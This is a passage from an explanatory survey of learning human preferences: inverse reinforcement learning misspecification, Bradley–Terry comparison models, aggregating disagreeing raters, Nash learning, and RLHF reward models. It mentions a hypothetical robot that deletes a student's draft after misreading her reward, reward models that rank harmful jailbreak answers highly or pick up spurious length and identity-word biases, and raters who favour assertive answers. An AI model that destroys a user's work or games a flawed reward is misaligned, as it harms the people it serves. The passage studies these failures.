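Asking the driver does not help either, because her answer is one more piece of behavior, and the robot needs to assume something about her honesty and self-knowledge to interpret it. Observing how she makes decisions internally might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand when she could fold. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better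 hand. She calls in both cases, but uses a different algorithm in each. An observer who could read the algorithm could tell the two cases apart, but only if the observer also knew what its parts stood for.

The choice of planner also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose a navigation app shows the driver advertisements for the bakery, and she begins to stop there every day. If the app models her as always rational, it will infer that she now wants a pastry every day and that the advertisements have served her well. If the model allows advertisements to impair her planning, her reward function can stay the same, and the extra stops count as mistakes the app has caused.

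### How wrong the human model can be

Designers have to assume some model of the demonstrator, and that model will be somewhat wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the common human models are robust to. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the model.

The assumption of optimal behavior tolerates no errors. Boltzmann rationality is much more tolerant. With enough data, the learned reward ranks every policy correctly even if β is wrong, provided the driver has the same β everywhere. The bakery road ranks higher whether its advantage is 1.39 or 0.69. If the driver chooses more carefully at some junctions than at others, the robot may rank some policies wrongly.

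Even then, it will correctly identify the best policy as long as the actions she takes most often in each situation are the best ones. Random slips don't violate this condition, however common they are, but a temptation she usually gives in to does. The theorem makes precise the intuition that Boltzmann rationality can handle noise but not systematic error.

With all the common models, IRL also depends on having the right discount rate, which specifies how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and the right description of how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate proved that if either is wrong, the learned reward may favor the wrong policy. At the time, they supposed that a nearly correct discount rate would still give a nearly correct ranking.

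Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this isn't guaranteed. They measure error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the assumed discount rate differs at all from the true one, the error can be as large as about 0.5.

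A loan roughly illustrates why. Someone who values money tomorrow at 90% of money today is indifferent to borrowing 90,000 today and repaying 100,000 tomorrow. A robot that assumes 91% will value this loan at −1,000. When it sees her take such loans half the time, as an indifferent person would, it will conclude that she gets something else out of them worth 1,000 to her. If the loan were ten times as large, the robot's error would be too, even with the same error in its discount rate. The theorem covers reward functions in which such delayed exchanges can be arbitrarily large.

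Small errors in the model of the person's behavior can also mislead the robot. At β = 1, a driver to whom the bakery road is worth 0.01 more than the other road takes it on 50.25% of trips, while one to whom it is worth 0.01 less takes it on 49.75%. The two drivers behave almost identically despite their opposite preferences, so a tiny error in the model can lead the robot to mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for every human model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality.

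These results may be less worrying in practice than they sound, because they show that large errors are possible, not that they are common. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid these errors. Their measure of error can also overstate the harm. It counts confusing the two drivers as the largest possible error, although each would lose only 0.01 per trip. But the robot can't be sure that the loss is so small. A driver with β = 0.001 who prefers the bakery road by 10 would also take it on 50.25% of trips, and the same mistake would lose her 10 per trip.

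Hong and colleagues' bound, which tightens as the human model improves, is more encouraging, but Skalse and Abate criticize how it measures error. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward functions, which treats 0.01 and −0.01 as very close even though they would lead the robot to choose different roads. Their analysis also requires that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and it leaves open how often its main condition, strong log-concavity, holds. In their favor, they checked their conclusions on control tasks with both human and simulated data, while Skalse and Abate's case is purely mathematical. Neither measure of error is ideal, because an owner would most like to know how much she loses when the robot acts on the reward it has learned, and that depends on both the size and the direction of her preferences.

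### Learning how people plan

Designers could let a network learn how people plan instead of writing down a better formula. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A robot that doesn't account for over-optimistic planning might infer that the student enjoys losing sleep. A robot that assumes the wrong bias may do no better. If it attributes the late nights to hyperbolic discounting, it might conclude that the student likes writing at night, and delete the draft so that there is more to write.

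Shah and colleagues simulated demonstrators moving around a grid with good and bad locations, where each move had some chance of taking the demonstrator sideways instead of in the intended direction. Some demonstrators were naive or sophisticated about temptation, as in Evans and colleagues' model. Others overestimated or underestimated how likely a move was to go as planned, and some could see only nearby rewards. The researchers trained a network to predict the demonstrator's moves from a map and a reward function. They could then keep the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the predictions matched the observed behavior.

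Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that this cannot work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps, and they add one of two other assumptions. In one version, the robot knows the reward function for some of the maps and learns the demonstrator's biases from those. In the other, it assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so the network's planning stays near optimal unless training on the data changes that. This second assumption rules out a demonstrator who seeks the worst outcome.

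Learning the planner sometimes gave a better estimate of the reward than assuming the wrong bias did. But the network could only approximate planning, and the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption about people did better overall. This comparison depends on how well networks could plan in 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms to improve as the networks did. Even with better networks, somebody would still have to state what the demonstrator wanted on the training maps or assume that she is nearly rational.

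### Giving up on the reward

If the designers remove the human model from IRL altogether, every reward function fits and there is no training target. They can keep a target if they try only to match the demonstrator's performance, not to recover her reward function. Abbeel and Ng proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot can perform nearly as well as the demonstrator, judged by her own reward function, even if it never discovers that function.

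This is possible for the same reason that Ziebart and colleagues matched counts. Suppose the driver's reward depends only on bakery visits and minutes on the road, in some unknown proportion, and her trips average 0.8 visits and 12 minutes. Any policy with the same averages earns the same average reward, whatever the proportion, so the robot doesn't need to know whether she likes the bakery or is merely used to it. All it has to assume about her is which features could matter to her. But the robot will also repeat her lapses, as a cloned policy would.

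Adversarial imitation, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, also needs no list of features. It trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to classify pairs of situations and actions as the demonstrator's or the robot's. The other network is the robot's policy, which gets a higher reward the more its behavior resembles the demonstrator's, as judged by the discriminator. Because the policy practices in the environment, it can learn to recover from its own mistakes, as with DAgger, but without an expert available during training.

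The discriminator's output serves as a reward during training, but it measures how the demonstrator's behavior currently differs from the robot's, not what she wants. It therefore changes as the robot improves. If the robot matched her perfectly, the discriminator could not tell them apart and would give every action the same score. A constant score favors no behavior over any other, so transferring it to another robot or another city would be useless.

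The loss becomes apparent when circumstances change. If the bakery moves to another street, a robot that has learned how much the driver values a pastry can plan a new route, while one that has learned only to match her trips will keep taking the old route until someone records new ones. IRL's advantage isn't guaranteed, though. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper also shows that a reward learned under one set of circumstances may favor the wrong policy under another, even when the human model is exactly right. For example, the driver may meet a certain neighbor at the bakery on half her visits. Her trips reveal how much she values going there on average, but not whether she goes because of the neighbor or in spite of him. If he moves away, the robot can't infer from those trips whether the bakery has become more or less attractive to her.

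## Learning from comparisons: the Bradley–Terry model of a noisy rater

People can often recognize good behavior that they couldn't demonstrate. Almost anyone can watch a simulated robot attempt two backflips and pick the better one, though few could steer it through a backflip joint by joint. Learning from comparisons turns such choices into a reward function, which is then used to train a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. This requires designers to assume something about how a rater chooses between two options, but nothing about how well a demonstrator plans. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, as the canonical basis for a reward model.

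### From choices to scores

The model gives each item a positive strength p. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths:

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, raters pick A 75% of the time. Now let each item's score r be the logarithm of its strength, so that p = exp(r). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p(A) gives the two-option Boltzmann formula, with β absorbed into the scores:

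P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% when the scores are equal. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a score means something only in relation to other scores.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the same formula from a different model of the rater. Each answer has a true score, the same for everyone. A rater perceives this score plus a bias of her own and always picks the answer that seems better to her. If the difference between a rater's biases towards answers A and B follows a logistic distribution across raters, the share who pick A equals the Bradley–Terry probability. A normal distribution gives a slightly different curve, the Thurstone model of 1927. The Bradley–Terry formula can therefore describe either one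 inconsistent rater or many consistent raters who disagree.

To fit the scores, designers minimize a loss that adds up, over all comparisons,

−ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

This is the same logarithmic penalty as in behavioral cloning, applied to verdicts instead of actions. The penalty is 0.13 if the winner's score is 2 higher than the loser's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability that the model assigned to the opposite verdict. When the scores differ by 2, a verdict for the lower-scored option therefore moves them about seven times as far as a verdict for the higher-scored one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward. Logistic regression is a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

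Fitting a separate score to each item requires many comparisons per item. Sun and colleagues give the example of a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In language model training, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so designers train a network to compute the score from the answer's content. A verdict on one answer then also affects the scores of similar ones.

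### Robots and Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to much more complex tasks than earlier work had. While a policy practiced a task, a person viewed pairs of clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A network learned from these comparisons to predict a reward for each moment, and a clip's score was the sum of its rewards. Meanwhile, the policy trained on the network's current predictions.

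On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to train policies that nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Human choices were as efficient as choices computed from the true reward on some tasks, and as little as half as efficient on others. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips, for which no reward function was available, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

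Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where people made 5,500 comparisons per game. In the racing game Enduro, the policy outperformed one trained by the same algorithm on the game's own score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level. The robotics results with human raters each come from a single training run, and one of the researchers did the rating for two of the tasks, so small differences between tasks may not mean much.

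The person had to keep making comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, the network captured just part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score any, and its volleys could go on forever.

### Errors that the score gap does not explain

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each item has a single score shared by all raters, and that only the gap between two scores affects how often raters err. Because the scores put the items in order, the model rules out circular preferences, in which raters usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading the model as a "local approximation" to a complex process. That seems right, but how good the approximation is depends on which assumption fails.

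Christiano and colleagues didn't fully trust the assumption about errors. Under the plain formula, raters faced with a gap of 8 should pick the worse clip about once in 3,000 comparisons. A single slip of attention would then cost a great deal, and training would distort the scores to accommodate it. The researchers instead assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time:

P(A over B) = 0.9 σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05.

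"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes a 10% chance that the rater chooses at random, so the predicted probability of either choice never goes below 5% or above 95%. The paper's reason is that people have some constant chance of error, however obvious the right answer is. The 10% figure is an assumption and was not estimated from raters' behavior.

Errors also seem to depend on what the rater is looking at. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the policy failed at Qbert because short clips of that game are confusing, which would make raters unreliable even when one clip is much better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. These answers aren't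 errors, but the formula can represent them only as noise or as the rater's own preferences.

### Whether people add up rewards

People may not judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash and is only scraped. The first clip has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

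Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible behavior. In a task without chance events,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a door 10 steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a sum of −2, so the usual formula predicts that raters will pick each half the time. The first clip has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 and the second a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. Putting the difference in regret into the logistic function gives a 98% chance that a rater prefers the first.

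To test this on people, the researchers taught participants a delivery game and told them what each event was worth in dollars, so the true reward was known. After removing those who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss per preference was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, roughly equivalent to giving each recorded choice a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well.

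The difference mattered more for the resulting policies. With plenty of data, both formulas led to near-optimal policies, but with little data, the regret formula did so more often. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward formula. Without these comparisons, its policy did worse than choosing actions at random.

A mathematical weakness in interpreting comparisons as sums of reward may explain part of this. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both sums equally and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. But changing −1 per step to +1 reverses the task, because the robot now gains by never reaching the door. Comparisons interpreted as sums can't distinguish these two goals, but Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons interpreted as regret always can, given unlimited data.

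Regret still assigns one score to each clip, but it assumes more about the rater than a sum does. She has to recognize good play and judge decisions rather than luck, marking down someone who buys a lottery ticket even when the ticket wins. The choice of formula has mattered less for chatbots so far, because designers usually treat a whole answer as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this effectively removes the difference between the formulas. They expect the choice to matter more when language models learn from longer sequences of decisions.

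### Pooling raters who disagree

Designers usually fit one set of scores to comparisons from many people. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Suppose also that no rater makes mistakes and that the designers ask about each pair equally often.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
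| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. No scores could fit all three rows. In the first two rows, A beats B and C by the same margin, so B and C should have equal scores, but every rater prefers B to C.

Minimizing the loss resolves this conflict by making each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so B gets the highest score. B scores higher than A only because it beats C more often than A does. If the designers dropped C, A would come first. A would also come first if they kept C but asked about A and B more than twice as often as about each of the other pairs.

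Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this holds in general. When raters see all pairs equally often and data are unlimited, the fitted scores rank items by their Borda count, the average chance that a rater prefers the item to another one. The Borda count is a well-known voting rule, so designers who fit a single Bradley–Terry model to a crowd are combining the raters' preferences by a vote, even if they didn't intend to.

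The rule isn't obviously bad, since B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of raters put A last. Which answer is better on average depends on how strongly people feel, which rankings don't record. Suppose the 60% value A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the 40% value B at 1 and A at 0. B then averages 0.94 and A averages 0.6. But with the same rankings, the 60% could value B at only 0.1 and the 40% could value it at 0.2. B's average would then fall to 0.14, while A's would still be 0.6, more than four times as high.

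Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The minority who need the grant benefit greatly from hearing about it. If mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and the rest better off by 50 units each, the average gain is 9.2 units, but responses that mention the grant win only 20% of comparisons. Training on those comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

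The researchers call a user's income "hidden context" because it affects her choice but the reward model never receives it. A rater's instructions and passing mistakes can also be hidden context. If hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every item, the fitted scores generally still rank items by their average value. Otherwise they may not, and the researchers prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover that order.

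Raters can also exploit the voting rule. If the 60% in the example pretend to prefer C to B, the win rates become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, so their favorite answer, A, wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on real comparisons in which some raters had been told to pick the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to give a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness data did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers. A model trained on both did so 25% of the time. Merging the two sets had hidden the conflict between the raters' instructions.

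The researchers then trained a model to output a range of possible scores for each answer and ranked answers by a score near the bottom of the range. This cut the jailbreak figure to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by only two points. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also replaces the single score with a distribution, and derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case. A range of scores can show that raters disagree, but someone still has to decide whose view should count.

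### How much average value a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average value users can lose when their choices are pooled. They assume that each user assigns her own values between 0 and 1 to the possible answers, and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula with a β shared by all users. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average value any policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of the best possible average value.

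If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

however many users take part. This is 1.08 at β = 1 and about 2.5 at β = 5. An example for β = 5 shows where the loss comes from. Just under 20% of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Members of the minority pick A over another answer 99% of the time and members of the majority 38% of the time, which averages out at 50%. Every other pair also splits evenly, so the comparisons give no hint that A is special. But its average value is about 0.2, against 0.08 for the others.

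The bound gets worse as β rises and raters become more reliable, because the randomness in their choices carries information about how strong their preferences are. A user who picks A 60% of the time has a weaker preference for it than one who picks it 99% of the time. If both picked their favorite every time, their comparisons would look identical.

For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, twice this minimum, and it can be far higher when training includes the usual restriction that the policy stay close to the model it started from. Suppose that most users love answer C, but the starting model almost never gives it, so the trained policy can't give it often either. The policy must mostly choose between A, which most users like a little, and B, which only a tiny minority wants. If nearly all the comparisons pit A or B against C, B may win slightly more of them than A because of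 the few users who want it. B then gets the higher score, and RLHF shifts almost all the probability to it. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with β.

These populations are constructed worst cases, so the results don't measure how much real users lose. They do show that collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't necessarily help. The analysis still assumes that each individual follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but it drops the assumption that everyone has the same scores.

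### Asking only for the right order

Sun and colleagues respond to doubts about the formula by assuming less. They argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly to pick the best one, so the size of the gaps between answers doesn't matter. They therefore assume only that raters are more likely to choose the better answer when the true gap is larger. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone curves both satisfy this assumption, as do many others.

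Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. Across more than 12,000 runs, the classifier was generally better than the Bradley–Terry model, and its advantage grew as raters made more mistakes. However, the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the verdicts were wrong.

These raters were existing reward models with errors added according to the logistic formula, so the experiments couldn't show whether human errors follow a different pattern. Sun and colleagues also used the learned scores only to pick the best of 500 answers, which requires only the correct order. The size of the gaps between scores also matters when training weighs the score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

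In the same experiments, comparing answers to different questions worked better than comparing answers to the same question. Answers to different questions tend to differ more in quality, so the simulated raters made fewer mistakes on them. But a person might find it harder to say whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre poem.

This approach keeps a model of the human in which each answer has one true score, shared by everyone, and errors depend only on the gap between scores. It doesn't help with disagreement between raters. In the example with A, B and C, a classifier would learn that the answers win 60%, 70% and 20% of their comparisons, and would rank B first, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

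### Choosing answers that no rival can beat

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a network that takes two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The network doesn't give each answer a score, so it can represent circular preferences, in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A group of raters can have circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Fitted to these preferences, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the exclusion of such cycles a decisive disadvantage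 of models of this type. The example doesn't show how common cycles are among the raters who train chatbots.

Without scores there is nothing to maximize directly, so Munos and colleagues set up a game between two policies. Each tries to produce the answer that people prefer. The training target is

the policy π that maximizes the minimum, over all rival policies π′, of P(π preferred to π′).

This is a Nash equilibrium, from which neither player can gain by switching. The resulting policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the circular example, it gives each answer a third of the time. In the example where the Bradley–Terry model put B first, it always gives A, which beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time. The result also depends less on which pairs the designers ask about, because the network predicts each pair separately. With limited data, though, the network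 will still be less accurate on pairs unlike those it was trained on.

In a text-summarization test judged by another language model, the best version beat an RLHF baseline in 60% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish which method is better, since the two rely on different learned models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds a possible instability in a simple form of self-play training and applies a stabilized version to language models.

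Nash learning still centers on a learned human model, the network that predicts people's choices, but without the assumption that a score lies behind those choices. The result depends on how many people prefer an answer, not on how much they care. The admissions chatbot would therefore still leave out the Pell Grant, because 80% of its users prefer answers without it. Gölz and colleagues do prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, even when the policy has to stay close to its starting point. Their proof has to reintroduce the Bradley–Terry formula for each user, because a guarantee about average value needs some link between choices and values.

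One way to do better is to give different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to policies that use information about which groups a user belongs to, taken for example from her account settings. The method matches the best possible guarantee for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test that simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The gain depends on whether the groups have distinct tastes. The chatbot could help low-income students only if some of the information it had about its users was related to their income.

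### Training raters to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the formula and try to change how raters choose between clips, without changing what the raters want. They tried to steer raters towards judging by summed reward, by regret, or by a variant of regret that gives credit for good luck.

One experiment showed raters the sum of rewards or the regret for each clip. The raters then followed the intended formula closely, but this can't be done in practice, because anyone who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward function. Another experiment taught raters to apply a formula themselves, which also worked well. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant for some formulas and settings but not others.

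Training raters to follow the formula keeps the explicit human model and makes it more accurate by changing the people it describes. It also makes the choice of formula more important. Raters who had learned to judge by sums would prefer the car that is about to hit the wall, so their answers would fit the model better but reveal less about what they want. The training also may not carry over to new tasks. When people had to apply it to one, they stopped following one of the formulas entirely, possibly because the procedure had tired them out. Designers would most need the training to work on new tasks, since they can teach the formula on a game with a known reward but want to use the raters where nobody knows the reward.

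## Reward models: networks trained to predict raters' approval

Training a chatbot on human judgment requires evaluating far more answers than people have time to read. RLHF uses a reward model, a learned model of human raters, to predict the judgments people don't have time to make. The chatbot is trained on these predictions, so the reward model's mistakes about raters can end up in the chatbot's behavior.

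### From raters' choices to a trained policy

Two OpenAI papers describe the procedure in detail. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied nearly the same method to requests of all kinds to produce the InstructGPT models.

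Both projects fine-tuned a pretrained language model on example answers by behavioral cloning. The resulting model wrote many of the answers that raters compared. The instructions for judging summaries listed six qualities, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style, and gave more weight to those near the top. Raters had no fixed rule for trading one quality against another, and were told they would learn to do this through practice and feedback. Before reading a post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons this way.

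For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. This is efficient because a ranking of four answers contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. But the comparisons within a ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset and treated each as separate evidence. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one ranking together.

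The reward model is a language model with a new final layer. The original layer gave a probability for every possible next token, and the new one gives a single score for the whole answer. Designers fit the model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

In the last step, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each InstructGPT policy wrote 256,000 answers during this step, and the training didn't need a person to read any of them. The policy starts out as a copy of the starting model, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far away:

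reward = r(x, y) − λ ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely than the starting model does, the logarithm is about 9.5, and with InstructGPT's λ of 0.02 the answer loses 0.19 points. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the starting model.

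Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason implies that designers can trust the reward model's predictions of human judgment only for answers like the ones raters compared.

The method works very well when judged by raters' preferences. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to summaries written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by behavioral cloning. Raters also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

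### Whose approval the network predicts

About 40 contractors, chosen partly for how often they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, produced the training data for InstructGPT. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Usually only one contractor judged a given set of answers, without knowing where the request came from or how the customer would use the answer. The researchers instructed contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure aligns a model with a specific group of people, not with human values in general.

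In an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers and the hired raters picked the same summary out of four only 46% of the time (guessing would give 25%). The raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the text, so the trained models learned to copy. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving their raters detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room, and by dismissing the least accurate. Their raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of test comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). So the raters, too, had learned to predict approval, in their case the researchers', and the reward model partly reflects the researchers' idea of a good summary.

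InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To test how well reward models predict the choices of new raters, Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. The new raters had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so this doesn't show how well the models would predict the public's choices.

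Whether 72% is a good score depends on how the raters' disagreement is spread across comparisons. If they are unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, two raters will agree about 73% of the time, and a perfect reward model could predict only about 73% of individual choices. If instead 84% of raters take the same side on every comparison, two raters will agree just as often, but a perfect model would be right 84% of the time. We therefore can't determine from the rate of agreement alone whether the network has nearly reached its limit. In summarization, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority verdict of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, so at least some of the disagreement there came from individual slips that a better model could ignore.

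### Length, common words and inherited values

A network that predicts choices well may rely on features that merely tend to accompany good answers, such as length. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit made the summary longer, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 89% of the time, about as often as people preferred it. When an edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred the edited version about three-quarters of the time, but the reward model scored it higher just under two-thirds of the time. The trained policies produced longer summaries than the starting models, and length accounted for about 5 percentage points of their advantage over the human-written summaries.

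Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched for such quirks more systematically in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten public reward models each score every token in its vocabulary (at least 128,000) as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "freedom".

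The lowest-ranked words were more worrying. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" one of its lowest scores, among fragments of computer code, and the Gemma-based one put "blacks" near words for violent crimes. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear unusually often in answers that raters rejected as unsafe. If so, the raters may have objected to hateful answers, and the network learned to give low scores to words for the people those answers were about.

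Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because common words are more often positive. When the researchers controlled for this, the effect remained in eight of the ten models for a question about the *worst* thing ever. How common a word is should have little to do with whether it answers that question.

The researchers then compared the reward models with EloEverything, a website where more than 12,000 people had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation was 0.29, so a reward model and the website put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Two reward models agreed on about 78% of pairs. The low correlation may exaggerate the problem, because the website's users are not the raters whose choices trained these networks, and one-word replies are unlike most of what a chatbot writes. The differences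 between the reward models are harder to explain away. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

Part of the explanation is the language model that each reward model starts from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, on the same comparisons with the same settings. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way before reward training.

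More comparisons reduced the difference but didn't always remove it. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 or more to overcome most of it. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. The researchers also found a striking gap between two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method deliberately preserved more of the original language model. A reward model's scores therefore seem to combine the raters' verdicts with a model of people that the base model had already learned from its pretraining text. Designers who choose a base model for its performance are also choosing some of the values that will influence scores where the raters' verdicts give too little guidance.

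### Assertiveness and sycophancy

Other faults come from the raters, and a reward model that accurately predicts their approval will reproduce them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested raters on answers that varied in assertiveness. Assertiveness distorted the raters' judgment of how many errors an answer contained, and they preferred the more assertive answers. They also gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preferences. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

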